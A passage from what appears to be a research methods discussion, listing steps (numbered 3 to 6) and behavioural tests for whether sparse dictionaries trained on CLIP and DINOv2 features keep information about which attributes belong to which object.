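3. Measure the attribute information I(F; x̂) as well. A dictionary that loses attributes and pairings in equal proportion is simply inaccurate, while one that keeps 95% of the attribute information and 40% of the binding information has turned objects into a list.
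4. Repeat the measurement after adding random noise to x, with the same average size as the dictionary's error. If noise does as much damage, the pairing is fragile, and the dictionary isn't to blame for discarding it in particular.
5. Compare the full grid of codes with its average, its maximum, and a bare list of which entries are active. This would separate what the dictionary loses from what the researcher loses by summarising it.
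6. Leave some coloured shapes out of the training of both the dictionary and the probe, then test on scenes that contain them. A dictionary with a separate entry for each familiar object could pass every other step and fail here.

A behavioural test needs a task in which the pairing matters. For CLIP, one could use the matrix that Koishigarina and colleagues fitted between images and captions, and check whether its accuracy on swapped colours stays high when x̂ replaces the image vector. For DINOv2, one could put the reconstructed patch tokens into a middle layer and measure how well a classifier on the output separates individual objects. If that score fell much further than the score for labelling regions by class, the dictionary would have preserved information about which kinds of thing are in the picture but not about which patches belong to which object.
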